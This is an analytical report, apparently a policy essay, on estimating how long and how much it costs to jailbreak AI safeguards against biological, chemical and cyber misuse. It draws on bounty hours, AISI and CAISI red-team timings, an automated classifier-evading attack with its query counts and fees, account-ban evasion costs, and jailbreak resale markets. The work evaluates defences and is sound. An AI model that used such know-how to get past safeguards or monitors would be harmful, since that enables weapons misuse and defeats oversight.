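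| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, from April 2026; five questions | Invitation only; effort not given | $25,000, later $50,000 | None found |
| OpenAI | Private programme, since July 2026 | Invitation only; effort not given | $50,000 | None found |

### What a handful of breaks can tell us

When testers in a bounty find no universal jailbreak, the hours of testing give an upper limit on how often they could find one. If all testers are equally good and find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3, so at 95% confidence the rate is no higher than 3/T. For the prototype bounty's 4,720 hours, that is at most one universal jailbreak per roughly 1,570 hours.

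The limit depends on the estimate of hours worked. It is one break per 1,080 hours if the testers worked 3,242 hours, and one per 2,480 if they worked 7,417. These figures are all upper limits on the rate of breaks, not estimates of how long a break would take. The true rate could be far lower, which would also be consistent with finding zero breaks.

In the public challenge, testers found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. This suggests a rate of one per 3,700 hours, but one event is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% interval, which includes every rate for which one break would be neither surprisingly many nor surprisingly few, runs from one break per 146,000 hours to one per 660 hours, or from 0.025 to 5.57 expected breaks in the whole challenge.

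The interval also depends on what is counted. If all four full passes count, it is one per 360 to one per 3,400 hours, which may be the better measure for an attacker willing to use several jailbreaks. If only the universal jailbreak counts, but the hours include all 13,960 visitors and are assumed to total 10,000, the interval is one per 1,800 to one per 395,000 hours.

These figures don't show that the prototype was harder to break than the system in the public challenge. If both were equally hard to break, a single break in their combined 8,420 hours would have had a 44% chance of occurring in the public challenge, so this result would not be surprising.

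Testers found no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours on the final successor system, but this result also can't rule out a rate of up to one per 580 hours. That limit is higher than the prototype's only because testers spent less time on the successor.

Anthropic prefers to compare systems by high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, because the amount of testing varied. The rate was 0.019 for the last-generation system and 0.005 for the final one. At the last-generation system's rates, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities and 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average. Even if the final system were no better, this test would therefore have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one high-risk vulnerability and a 32% chance of finding no universal jailbreaks. The final system is probably better, however, given the other improvements to it.

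Anthropic also points out that the final system had the longest minimum time to a high-risk vulnerability, at 30 hours. This comparison is weak, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if both systems are equally hard to break.

### Testers are not interchangeable

The calculations count every hour of testing equally, so they give 1,000 people who each work four hours the same chance of success as 80 people who each work 50. But the winners of the public challenge all needed at least 33 hours, so in practice the first group might find nothing and the second might find several jailbreaks.

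Most participants spent much less time than the winners. The average was about 11 hours in the public challenge and about 26 among active testers in the prototype bounty. Many of the hours in both totals therefore came from people who stopped before they were likely to succeed. A limit of one break per 1,570 pooled hours could greatly understate the risk from a small group that keeps working for weeks.

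Skill matters as much as persistence. Participants in the public challenge spent a combined 3,700 hours for each universal jailbreak, but the winners averaged only 50 hours each. The 3,700-hour figure is more relevant to attackers of unknown skill, and the 50-hour figure to those with proven skill. But 50 hours is probably too low for skilled attackers in general, because the average leaves out those who worked just as long and failed, as well as anyone who needed more than the week the challenge lasted.

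Counting people instead of hours removes the need to assume that testers are equally skilled. None of the 183 active testers in the prototype bounty found a universal jailbreak. At 95% confidence, no more than about 1.6% of similar testers, or one in 60, would have found one in the time they gave. This result still applies only to people like those Anthropic recruited.

Anthropic and OpenAI look for experience when vetting bounty testers, which should make the testers better than a random sample of would-be attackers. But the companies also lose skilled people who won't sign a non-disclosure agreement or don't want to deal with an AI company. More than half of the people Anthropic invited to the prototype bounty never became active.

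The way a bounty awards prizes can reduce the number of breaks that testers report. OpenAI's first three bounties reserved the main prize for the first winner, so a tester who thought someone else was ahead had less reason to continue. Anthropic's standing programme avoids this problem by paying for each new universal jailbreak, but neither company can count unreported jailbreaks.

Secrecy limits what outsiders learn about the breaks that testers report. If a company ran five bounties, each with a one in three chance of producing no universal jailbreak, it would have about an 87% chance of at least one clean result. If it published only that one, its safeguards would look much stronger than they were. There is no evidence that either company has done this, and Anthropic has published several results that reflect badly on its systems, including the four universal jailbreaks against the last-generation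 classifiers.

The non-disclosure agreements are partly justified, because a working jailbreak or a list of dangerous questions could help an attacker. But OpenAI could publish the number of active testers, their hours, the number of valid reports and the best score for all four of its programmes without revealing any prompts or helping attackers. Anthropic could do the same for its standing programme. Ideally, both would commit to this before testing starts, so that they could not choose to publish only if the results were flattering.

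## How long government experts needed

By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, in one case within 10 minutes. Bounty hunters have spent thousands of hours on some systems without finding one. AISI's testers attack models professionally, and developers often show them how the safeguards work, so their times are not directly comparable with those of bounty hunters.

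### How AISI tests safeguards

AISI began testing frontier models in November 2023. Its first technical results, from May 2024, covered safeguards as well as the models' abilities in chemistry, biology and hacking. By the end of its first year, AISI had evaluated 16 models. It used automated questions to assess each one quickly, and had specialists in particular threats test the models in more depth.

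Davies's team at AISI has spent two years attacking the safeguards of most leading developers, and it has not seen intelligence become the main reason models resist attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), a talk about this work, Davies recalled that some people in the field had expected jailbreaks to become less of a problem because smarter models might understand when someone was trying to misuse them.

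OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes one of these collaborations. In May 2025, AISI began attacking the biological safeguards that OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitors, the models that check conversations for misuse, which helped them find weaknesses faster. OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that AISI could attack others separately, and disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

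The testing went in rounds, with AISI attacking a prototype, OpenAI strengthening it, and AISI attacking again. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August, and OpenAI built custom configurations for later rounds based on AISI's earlier findings. AISI's team included biosecurity specialists and people who attack AI systems, and it used both manual and automated attacks.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI made changes to the product, fixed how it enforced its policies, and retrained its classifiers. Several of the weaknesses came from how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material through without triggering moderation. Testers would have missed these if they had tested only the model or the classifier.

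Towards the end of testing, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks that evaded the whole system, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many moderation flags. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding. That is plausible, but AISI did not test it because OpenAI had turned off account bans. OpenAI does not say how many hours any of these jailbreaks took.

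Anthropic has given AISI similar help. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that government researchers received non-public configurations, internal security information, early safeguards and classifier data. AISI says its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the developers' non-public tools and safeguard details made this work possible.

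All this helps AISI find weaknesses, which is the main purpose of the tests, but it makes it harder to estimate from AISI's hours how long anyone else would need. A tester who can read why a monitor blocked a request will usually need fewer attempts than one who sees only a refusal. AISI also says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods because the work is sensitive, so outsiders can't repeat a test to check its timing.

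### The American tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does related work, but OpenAI's accounts of it don't cover how long CAISI needed to break biological safeguards. In July 2025, CAISI attacked ChatGPT agent to test its general security, not its biological safeguards. It found two vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The attack worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

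CAISI has also tested whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security, according to OpenAI's April 2026 system card for the model. CAISI used a version close to the one OpenAI launched and another that refused less often. It found no broad increase in capability over a version of GPT-5 trained to comply with requests. This kind of test measures how much a compliant model would help an attacker, but not how long the attacker would need to get past its safeguards.

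CAISI may have done more work on safeguards with Anthropic. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that both CAISI and AISI had access to its systems at various stages of development. All times in the rest of this section come from AISI.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published results from tests of the biological safeguards on two AI systems released six months apart. An expert broke the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a vulnerability that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak.

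AISI links this progress to extra layers of defence at several companies. These include better safety training, classifiers that monitor conversations as they happen, and more work to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

AISI timed how long it took to get a high rate of compliance, but compliant answers can still be inaccurate. AISI also claims that its universal jailbreaks in general reliably extracted forbidden information "with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model" without safeguards. If so, its attacks reduced the models' abilities much less than the two jailbreaks Anthropic tested on Claude Opus 4. Skilled testers may be better at finding attacks that leave a model's abilities intact. AISI gives no scores for this claim, so it is hard to tell how close the accuracy was.

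### How much weight the 40-fold figure can bear

Davies calls the time needed for an attack a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. Several weaknesses in the 40-fold comparison help explain why.

How long a system takes to break depends on what attackers already know as well as on the strength of its safeguards. The expert only had to find and apply an existing attack to break the earlier system, but had to invent a new one for the later system. If nobody had published the first attack, the earlier system might also have lasted for hours with the same safeguards. Anyone who obtained AISI's new attack before the developer fixed the weakness might have broken the later system in minutes.

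The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the shorter time, which could come down to luck. If the expert had taken five minutes to find the public attack, the same seven hours would have been an 84-fold increase, about double the headline figure. If the expert had taken twenty minutes, it would have been a 21-fold increase, about half the headline figure.

Chance could matter even more, because each system has only one recorded time. If both systems were equally hard to break and the testers had a constant chance of success per hour, the probability that a particular one of the two tests would take at least r times as long as the other would be 1/(1 + r), or about 2.3% for r = 42. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the true difference is very uncertain. Assuming a constant chance of success per hour for each system, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs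 from about 1.1 to 1,600.

A constant chance of success is a crude assumption, especially for a test that began with a public attack. A public attack was enough to break the earlier system, whereas the later one required a new attack from an expert. That difference, rather than the ratio, is probably the best evidence of progress, and it is a real improvement even if the true ratio is 10 or 100.

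AISI did not name the two systems it compared or say whether they came from the same developer. It acknowledges that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and types of misuse are measured, and that basic, widely available jailbreaks still work on some recent systems. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, nevertheless said the increase happened "between model generations". That phrase suggests a typical gain from one generation to the next, which two selected systems cannot establish.

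Two results are too few to forecast from. If the time needed to break a system kept rising 40-fold every six months, it would double about every five weeks. The next system would take 280 hours to break, and the one after that more than 11,000. But Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

#### What the hours leave out

AISI counts the hours its experts spent on a particular system and leaves out the years they spent learning how to attack models. If an attacker needed 500 hours of practice before being able to do the same seven hours of work, the first break would take 507 hours. The next might take only seven, so the practice matters most for someone who wants to break a single system once.

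The team's experience also affects the comparison. If its members had become better at attacking models by the later test, they would have broken that system faster than they could have six months earlier, and the 40-fold figure would understate how much the safeguards had improved. The same people could check this by attacking the older system again, although the public attack might still work in minutes.

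On the other hand, the developer may have learned to stop this particular team. OpenAI improved its monitors by testing them against universal jailbreaks that AISI had found, which could make a system harder for AISI to break without making it equally hard for people who use different techniques. AISI doesn't say whether the later system had gone through this process. If it had, the seven hours AISI needed might overstate how long another expert team would take.

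Seven working hours could also be one long day for one person or several short sessions over a month. A defender who reviews stored conversations and tries to ban suspicious users has many more chances to catch someone who comes back for weeks, because someone who finishes in a day may be gone before a reviewer looks at the account.

AISI's comparison leaves out how much access the testers had to either system and how many blocked requests they made. If they could see the monitor's reasoning for only one system, the ratio would partly reflect that difference. AISI could make the figure much more useful by publishing the number of testers, the elapsed days, the type of access and the number of flags for each test, without naming the systems or describing the attacks.

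### One model, two very different times

Davies says his team took about five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Greater intelligence can't explain this roughly 30-fold difference, because the underlying model was the same. He attributes it to the developer's investment in guarding against a narrow set of requests.

Classifiers cover only chosen topics, so someone asking about a dangerous pathogen has to get past both a classifier and the model's trained refusals, while someone asking about fraud may face only the refusals.

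Investment is probably not the whole explanation, though. The UK AI Security Institute points out that requests with few harmless uses are easier to block without disrupting legitimate work. Some biological requests may fit that description better than requests in areas where harmful and ordinary work overlap more, so a developer could spend the same amount on two areas and still end up with stronger protection in one.

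This contrast also helps explain why public claims about jailbreaks seem to conflict. A company may report that a new model resists attacks, and within hours somebody posts a harmful answer from it online. Both can be right if the company tested biological misuse and the post concerned something else. A screenshot of toxic text, for example, is weak evidence that the model would give detailed help with a weapon.

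The five-hour figure also doesn't apply to every biological question. Davies was describing requests within the scope of the safeguards, and AISI found that coverage could be uneven even within one type of misuse. Models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Neither of AISI's comparisons gives a separate time for chemical weapons. The seven-hour figure doesn't apply to both biological and chemical misuse, because a developer whose classifiers cover only biology may provide much less protection against chemical misuse.

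#### Capability and resistance

The weak link between models' science scores and their resistance to attack supports the same conclusion. AISI measured resistance with attacks collected in a public competition and found an R² of 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31), so differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. As Davies notes, more capable models tended to resist slightly better, but the effect was small compared with a 40-fold difference.

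This result is only indirect evidence about biological weapons, because the competition, which AISI ran with Gray Swan, tested the security of AI agents against a range of malicious requests. A model's capability might matter more, or less, for biological requests that dedicated classifiers screen. AISI warns that a more capable model could be easier to attack if the developer didn't improve the defences around it to match.

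The within-model contrast is stronger evidence that targeted defences matter more than a model's intelligence. But it comes from one model and two approximate times, so it can't show how much protection a given investment provides.

### Figures from 2026

In the later GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against the model's safeguards for cyber misuse, rather than biological or chemical misuse. The jailbreak drew forbidden content from the model on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acted as an agent.

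OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not check whether the final configuration worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and the card does not show how long the launched version would have lasted against the same team.

| System | Type of misuse | Time AISI's experts needed |
|---|---|---|
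| Earlier system in the December 2025 comparison | Biological | 10 minutes, with a public attack |
| Later system in the December 2025 comparison | Biological | More than 7 hours, with a new attack |
| Unnamed model in Davies's talk | Biological | About 5 hours |
| Same model in Davies's talk | Other harms | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, before the final safeguard updates, 2026 | Cyber | 6 hours |

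The six-hour and seven-hour figures cover different types of misuse and probably different systems, so comparing them doesn't show whether safeguards stopped improving. If biology is usually better defended than other areas, six hours for cyber could be a sign of progress, but the table has no cyber times for GPT-5.5's predecessors to test that against.

The GPT-5.5 system card does not state how long testers took to break the biological safeguards. OpenAI says that expert red-teamers could make the model itself fail with sustained effort, but that a separate classifier identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. At launch, the full set of safeguards blocked every serious biological jailbreak that the testers had found and OpenAI had verified. Without the number of testers or the hours they worked, we can infer little from this result about how soon someone would find a new jailbreak.

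SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also examined GPT-5.5 before its release. It found that the model consistently recognised high-risk requests and refused to give detailed practical help. But SecureBio did not systematically test jailbreaks, so its results describe how the model responds to people who ask openly. SecureBio remained unsure whether a highly motivated user could get around the safeguards.

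In September 2026, OpenAI reported that four private red-teaming companies had attacked GPT-6 Astra and found no jailbreak that met its criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get the model to do things that OpenAI's policies forbid without ruining its ability to do them well. The companies could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, which gave them an advantage over ordinary users. Their attacks were a more demanding test than a set of fixed prompts.

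OpenAI did not say how long the companies worked, which makes the result much less informative. By the same calculation as for the bounties, 100 hours of testing without breaking the safeguards would rule out only rates above one break per 33 hours, while 5,000 hours would rule out rates above one per 1,667 hours.

OpenAI's card for Astra also includes a SecureBio test, in which Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests a model should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. The test measures which requests the safeguards block and doesn't give a time for breaking them. AISI's contribution to the card covers whether people can monitor the model's reasoning, not biological misuse.

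OpenAI increasingly reports its own effort in computing time. It spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. For Astra, it estimates 200,000 for one part of the work, counting only the computation of the model under attack. These figures measure how much searching the company did and don't show how long it took to find anything. They also can't be converted into expert hours, because an automated search may try many variations of a bad idea that a specialist would quickly drop.

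None of the titles of AISI's blog posts up to 26 October 2026 gives a newer time for biology. In February AISI announced an automated attack on the best-defended systems, and in May it began a collaboration with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards. AISI may get less access to some other models before they launch. eWeek reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI's pre-release testing and planned to provide it later. AISI could still time an attack on a model it receives late, but by then users with access would already be relying on the safeguards.

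### Why thousands of hours and seven hours can both be right

Testers in Anthropic's prototype bounty worked for an estimated 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Testers in its public challenge needed about 3,700 hours to find one, while AISI's expert needed seven hours. Taken at face value, these figures mean the public challenge's system was more than 500 times as hard to break as the one AISI's expert tested.

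Most of that 500-fold gap exists because the bounty totals include hours spent by people who failed, while AISI's figure covers one successful effort by specialists. Successful testers averaged 50 hours in the public challenge and 27 on Anthropic's last-generation system, so AISI's expert was about four to seven times as fast as they were.

Those averages leave out people of similar ability who failed. AISI succeeded against every system it tested, so it has no failed tests to leave out, but it has published times for only a few of those systems.

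The same safeguards can take a group seven hours or thousands of hours to break, depending on how much of the testing specialists do. Suppose that a specialist breaks a system in seven hours on average and nobody else in the group can break it. If specialists contribute one of every 530 hours of testing, the group will spend about 3,700 hours per break.

The prototype bounty suggests that this level of skill is scarce. Its active testers worked about 26 hours each on average. If one of them had been able to break the system at a constant rate of once per seven hours, the chance of no break in 26 hours would have been e^(−26/7), or about 2%. Either nobody in the bounty could attack the prototype as effectively as AISI attacked the system it tested, or the prototype was considerably harder to break. The second explanation is also credible because the prototype was too strict for real use.

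The strongest evidence that skill matters comes from Anthropic's two-stage classifier system, in which outside experts found universal jailbreaks and bounty testers found none. Both groups tested the same system, so a difference between systems can't explain the result, but the experts also had the advantage of automated tools.

Access probably explains some of AISI's speed. Its testers can work with the developer's engineers, inspect the safeguards one at a time and, in OpenAI's case, read the monitors' reasoning. This is a bigger advantage over someone with an ordinary account, who could be banned after a few suspicious requests, than over the testers in Anthropic's prototype bounty, who also had a description of the system and feedback on which answers had passed.

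The standards also differ. Anthropic's prototype bounty required passing answers to all ten questions, whereas AISI looked for a high rate of compliance across harmful requests, which might allow a few failures. Some of AISI's jailbreaks might therefore not have won the bounty, though others might have won easily, given AISI's claim that its attacks preserve nearly all of the model's accuracy. One standard can't be converted into the other without results for each question.

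Thousands of hours of testing are hard to interpret without knowing how many came from people who had broken similar systems before. OpenAI's safeguard tests for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 included more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns, yet AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the same products' safeguards. The same kinds of testers might not have found them even with more hours.

Developers could measure the effect of skill by giving bounty hunters and government experts the same system, questions and access, and recording the hours every participant spent, including those who failed. They could then vary the access to see how much inside information helps. AISI and the developers already have most of what they would need.

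## What a break costs

Whether a jailbreak's cost deters anyone depends on what attackers would spend. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes that developers use safeguard tests to estimate how much time and money misuse would take, then compare that with an estimate of attackers' willingness to pay. Suppose that 40 of 100 would-be attackers would spend $700 on a jailbreak and only two would spend $50,000. Safeguards that raised the cost from $700 to $50,000 would then put off 38 of the 40. A developer can only make this comparison if it knows the full cost, which has five main parts:

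total cost = query fees + (hours of labour × hourly rate) + accounts + cost of delay + (chance of being caught × cost of being caught)

Published figures usually cover only one part of the cost. AISI's seven hours are a measure of labour with no dollar value attached, and the best-known dollar figures include query fees but not labour. Delay and the risk of getting caught are the hardest parts to put in dollars. A delay gives the developer time to fix the weakness, and getting caught could mean prison. For someone who would pay $1 million to avoid prison and estimates a 1% chance of going there, that risk adds $10,000 to the cost.

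### What the query fees leave out

In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that got past two deployed classifier systems. The query fees were about $330 for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and about $210 for OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. In AISI's paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the attack's average rubric score on new questions about biological misuse was 25.5% against Anthropic's system and 75.6% against OpenAI's. Some extra work on the prompts raised the score against Anthropic's system to 68%, but AISI gives no separate cost for that work.

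The fees were low because each query cost a twentieth of a cent or less, but the attack needed 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. At one query per second, the attacks would take about eight and nine days, respectively.

AISI also used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it says repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. If a developer banned each account after 1,000 queries and a replacement cost $20, an attacker would need 660 accounts for Anthropic's system and 800 for OpenAI's. The accounts would cost $13,200 for Anthropic's system, or 40 times the query fees, and $16,000 for OpenAI's, or 76 times the fees. Both the ban threshold and the $20 price are invented, and a ban after 100 queries would make the total cost of the accounts ten times as high. Opening hundreds of accounts could also attract attention.

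Labour is probably the largest omission. AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. AISI has withheld the code, the finished jailbreaks and some of the details, so an outsider would probably need longer. The attack has nevertheless spread beyond AISI. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records that Wang implemented it and ran it against deployed safeguards. The paper also credits partnerships with AISI and its American counterpart for some of the jailbreaks in the study.

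Both developers confirmed the main result. Anthropic told AISI that it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had beaten its classifiers under these conditions, and that this one would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI said it knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten its input classifier without starting from attacks written by people. Both companies have since developed mitigations for this attack and are still testing their defences with AISI. The fees of $330 and $210 therefore apply to the systems before those changes, and AISI has not published equivalent figures for the updated systems. AISI thinks better classifiers alone may not be enough, and recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries.

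### A formula for the cost of searching

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), published by FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates query fees more systematically. It is based on tests of four models in July 2026 with a large pool of candidate jailbreaks. The estimated cost is the price of one attempt, multiplied by the number of candidates an attacker tries before finding a universal jailbreak and by the average number of attempts per candidate. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. The formula assumes that the attacker first tests each candidate on eight requests and runs a full test on 103 only if the candidate looks promising. It also raises the cost if the successful candidates are mostly variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer independent ways to break the safeguards.

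The estimated cost of a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons was $102 for Grok 4.5 and $307 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models, and none in any domain on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Where the search found none, FAR.AI estimates the cost at more than $14,200.

The $14,200 is a lower limit that depends on how much FAR.AI searched. It comes from the same rule used to calculate a maximum break rate from the bounties' hours without a break. If no candidate works, at 95% confidence a pool of that size would contain no more than about three universal jailbreaks on average, so finding one should cost at least a third as much as testing the whole pool. A search ten times as large that also found nothing would raise the limit to about $142,000 even if the safeguards hadn't changed, so the limit can't be used to rank the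 systems that survived.

The biology result also depends on FAR.AI's automated grader, which missed 20 of the 60 biological answers that human reviewers judged to be successful jailbreaks. If it missed a third of the successes in the main test too, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of biological requests would appear to work on only 60%, below the 75% standard. This matters more for Grok and Gemini than for the Claude and GPT models, for which reviewers found no successful jailbreaks in the sample FAR.AI used to check the grader.

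The same test data can produce very different estimates. The estimated cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for cyber misuse is $24 if FAR.AI divides its total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Under the formula, it is $206 for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak, and $954 if that attacker skips the quick test. FAR.AI found that changing the settings affected the dollar figures but not the models' ranking.

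None of these figures includes labour, but skilled labour can greatly reduce the fees. When FAR.AI used software to combine techniques at random, 63 of 1,000 candidates (6%) were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5, and 18 (2%) were on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations, 385 of 500 (77%) were universal on Grok and 231 of 500 (46%) on Gemini. At those higher rates an attacker would have to buy far fewer queries, but would need to pay an experienced red-teamer or have the same skills.

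The formula also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. FAR.AI's tests excluded attacks that, like AISI's, adapt to the target's responses. That exclusion is one reason AISI could break a system for $330 while FAR.AI puts the cost for a newer model from the same developer at more than $14,200. The newer safeguards may also be stronger. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that its figures measure how hard an attack is to find and are "not a price anyone would pay on a market".

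### A worked bill

Including labour changes the cost far more than refining the fees in any way would. The table below is based on an assumed $100 an hour for skilled labour and the higher of AISI's two fees. It leaves out accounts, delay and the risk of being caught.

| What the attacker does | Labour | Query fees | Total | Fees as a share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develops a new automated attack | 500 hours, $50,000 | $330 | $50,330 | 0.7% |
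| Reproduces a known attack with its inventors' help | 160 hours, $16,000 | $330 | $16,330 | 2% |
| Has an expert find a jailbreak | 7 hours, $700 | Not published | $700 plus fees | Unknown |

The first total depends mostly on the number of hours. Doubling the hours would almost double it, while tripling the fees would raise it by about 1%. Five hundred hours is about three months of full-time work for one person, which may be too low an estimate for AISI's project. AISI names six authors, and three months of full-time work by all six would have cost about $300,000. The 160 hours in the second row equal four working weeks, which is one possible reading of AISI's "several weeks".

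The $700 estimate depends on the attacker already having an expert who will work for $100 an hour. Adding 500 hours of practice at that rate would raise the cost to $50,700. A specialist might also refuse to help with a weapon or demand much more, and at $1,000 an hour the seven hours would cost $7,000. A committed member of a violent group, however, might work for nothing. The group would then pay little beyond fees and accounts, though it would still need the time and take the risk.

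An attacker may also need more than a first break. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that AISI jailbroke Claude Fable 5 within hours for single questions and answers, but that extending the jailbreak to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent took days. If the extension took one person three eight-hour days, the labour would cost $2,400.

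At the same rate of $100 an hour, the average winner's 50 hours in Anthropic's public challenge would cost $5,000, and the 3,700 hours worked by all the counted participants would cost $370,000. An attacker who can't tell good jailbreakers from bad ones would have to pay many who fail, so the cost could be much closer to $370,000.

### When someone else has already paid

Whoever breaks the system first bears most of these costs. If 100 people each ran a finished copy of the automated attack, the $50,000 of development would average $500 per person. Each would also pay $330 in fees, for a total of $830, and fees would make up 40% of that total instead of 0.7% for a single user. Each person would still have to send hundreds of thousands of queries, so accounts could easily cost more than everything else.

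A copy of the resulting jailbreak would be cheaper still, because its user could skip the search. It would cost almost nothing to use until the developer fixed the weakness or banned the user. AISI therefore has good reason to withhold both its code and the jailbreaks. A single cost-to-break figure can also be misleading, because a cost of $50,000 might stop nearly everyone from developing an attack without stopping anyone who receives a copy. CNAS recommends that governments judge a jailbreak partly by its "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce it.

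Some violent groups already share jailbreaking knowledge without selling it. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISIS has offered jailbreak training since 2023 and has taught commanders of Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, to get around AI safety filters. The German broadcaster DW describes research that found extremists sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Neither report shows that these groups have beaten the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. But when a group shares a jailbreak, the cost to each user could be far below the cost of finding it.

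### What bounty prizes reveal about price

A bounty prize is the amount a developer offers for a jailbreak. It doesn't show what a seller would accept or a criminal would pay. OpenAI doubled its prize, but that alone doesn't mean its safeguards had become twice as expensive to break.

Prizes are also a poor measure of labour costs. Anthropic reached its estimate of $520 an hour by assuming that a skilled tester was certain to win the top prize after 50 hours. In the prototype bounty, it paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour. Testers may have accepted so little because they enjoyed the work, wanted the recognition or overestimated their chances of winning. Someone who breaks safeguards for a criminal would probably want more, because they get no public recognition and take a legal risk.

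Whether a prize would cover the cost of AISI's automated attack depends on which costs are counted. Anthropic's current top prize of $35,000 is more than 100 times the $330 in query fees, but only about 70% of the total cost of $50,330. A tester who could reuse the software to win several prizes might still make a profit.

A prize sets a rough minimum price for a jailbreak if the person who found it can claim the prize, since there is little financial reason to sell a jailbreak for $10,000 when the developer would pay $35,000. But many people can't claim a prize, or don't want to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, point out that testers must gain admission, sign a non-disclosure agreement and let the developer grade their work against a rubric they can't see. The developer has a reason to understate a jailbreak's severity, because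 admitting a serious one hurts its reputation. If there is a 50% chance that the developer accepts the report, a $35,000 prize is worth $17,500 on average, and less to a tester who values being free to publish.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, pay nothing for jailbreaks. They either exclude them from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that could have been valuable to a criminal. The email included redacted evidence that the jailbreak produced instructions for a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

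A buyer might also pay far less than the prize. The seller could sell the jailbreak again or report it to the developer for a bounty, and the developer's fix would make the buyer's copy useless. Buyers without scientific training would struggle to check whether the answers were correct. Anthropic argued in 2025 that a black-market purchase was unlikely, because the seller would have to find the jailbreak well before bounty hunters and other testers did, and sell it only to people who wouldn't reveal it. One of those few buyers would have to want a weapon, and buying the jailbreak would raise that person's risk of being detected. Anthropic also thinks people have limited incentive to look for such jailbreaks because its classifiers block a narrow range of topics. This seems plausible, but one rich and determined buyer could still pay a high price.

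### Is anyone selling them?

People sell access to AI systems without safeguards, but the known sellers serve cybercriminals. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found a subscription service on a hacking forum that can generate malware. *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (Todd) describes another service that resells jailbroken access to Grok, with five public price tiers. Both sell a subscription rather than a jailbreak, so the seller can keep the method secret and charge for it repeatedly. This avoids some of the problems that would make buyers reluctant to pay for the jailbreak itself.

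Jailbreakers discover methods on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram, according to IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*. This research is also about cybercrime.

There appears to be no public evidence of anyone selling a jailbreak for biological or chemical weapons. This is only weak evidence that no such market exists, because a private sale would leave few traces and a company that discovered one might not disclose it. Without public evidence of sales, nobody can check the bounties against a market price. Anthropic, which watches for such markets, says it may raise its prizes if it finds that universal jailbreaks are worth more than it offers.

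## What happens once a jailbreak is found or an attacker is noticed

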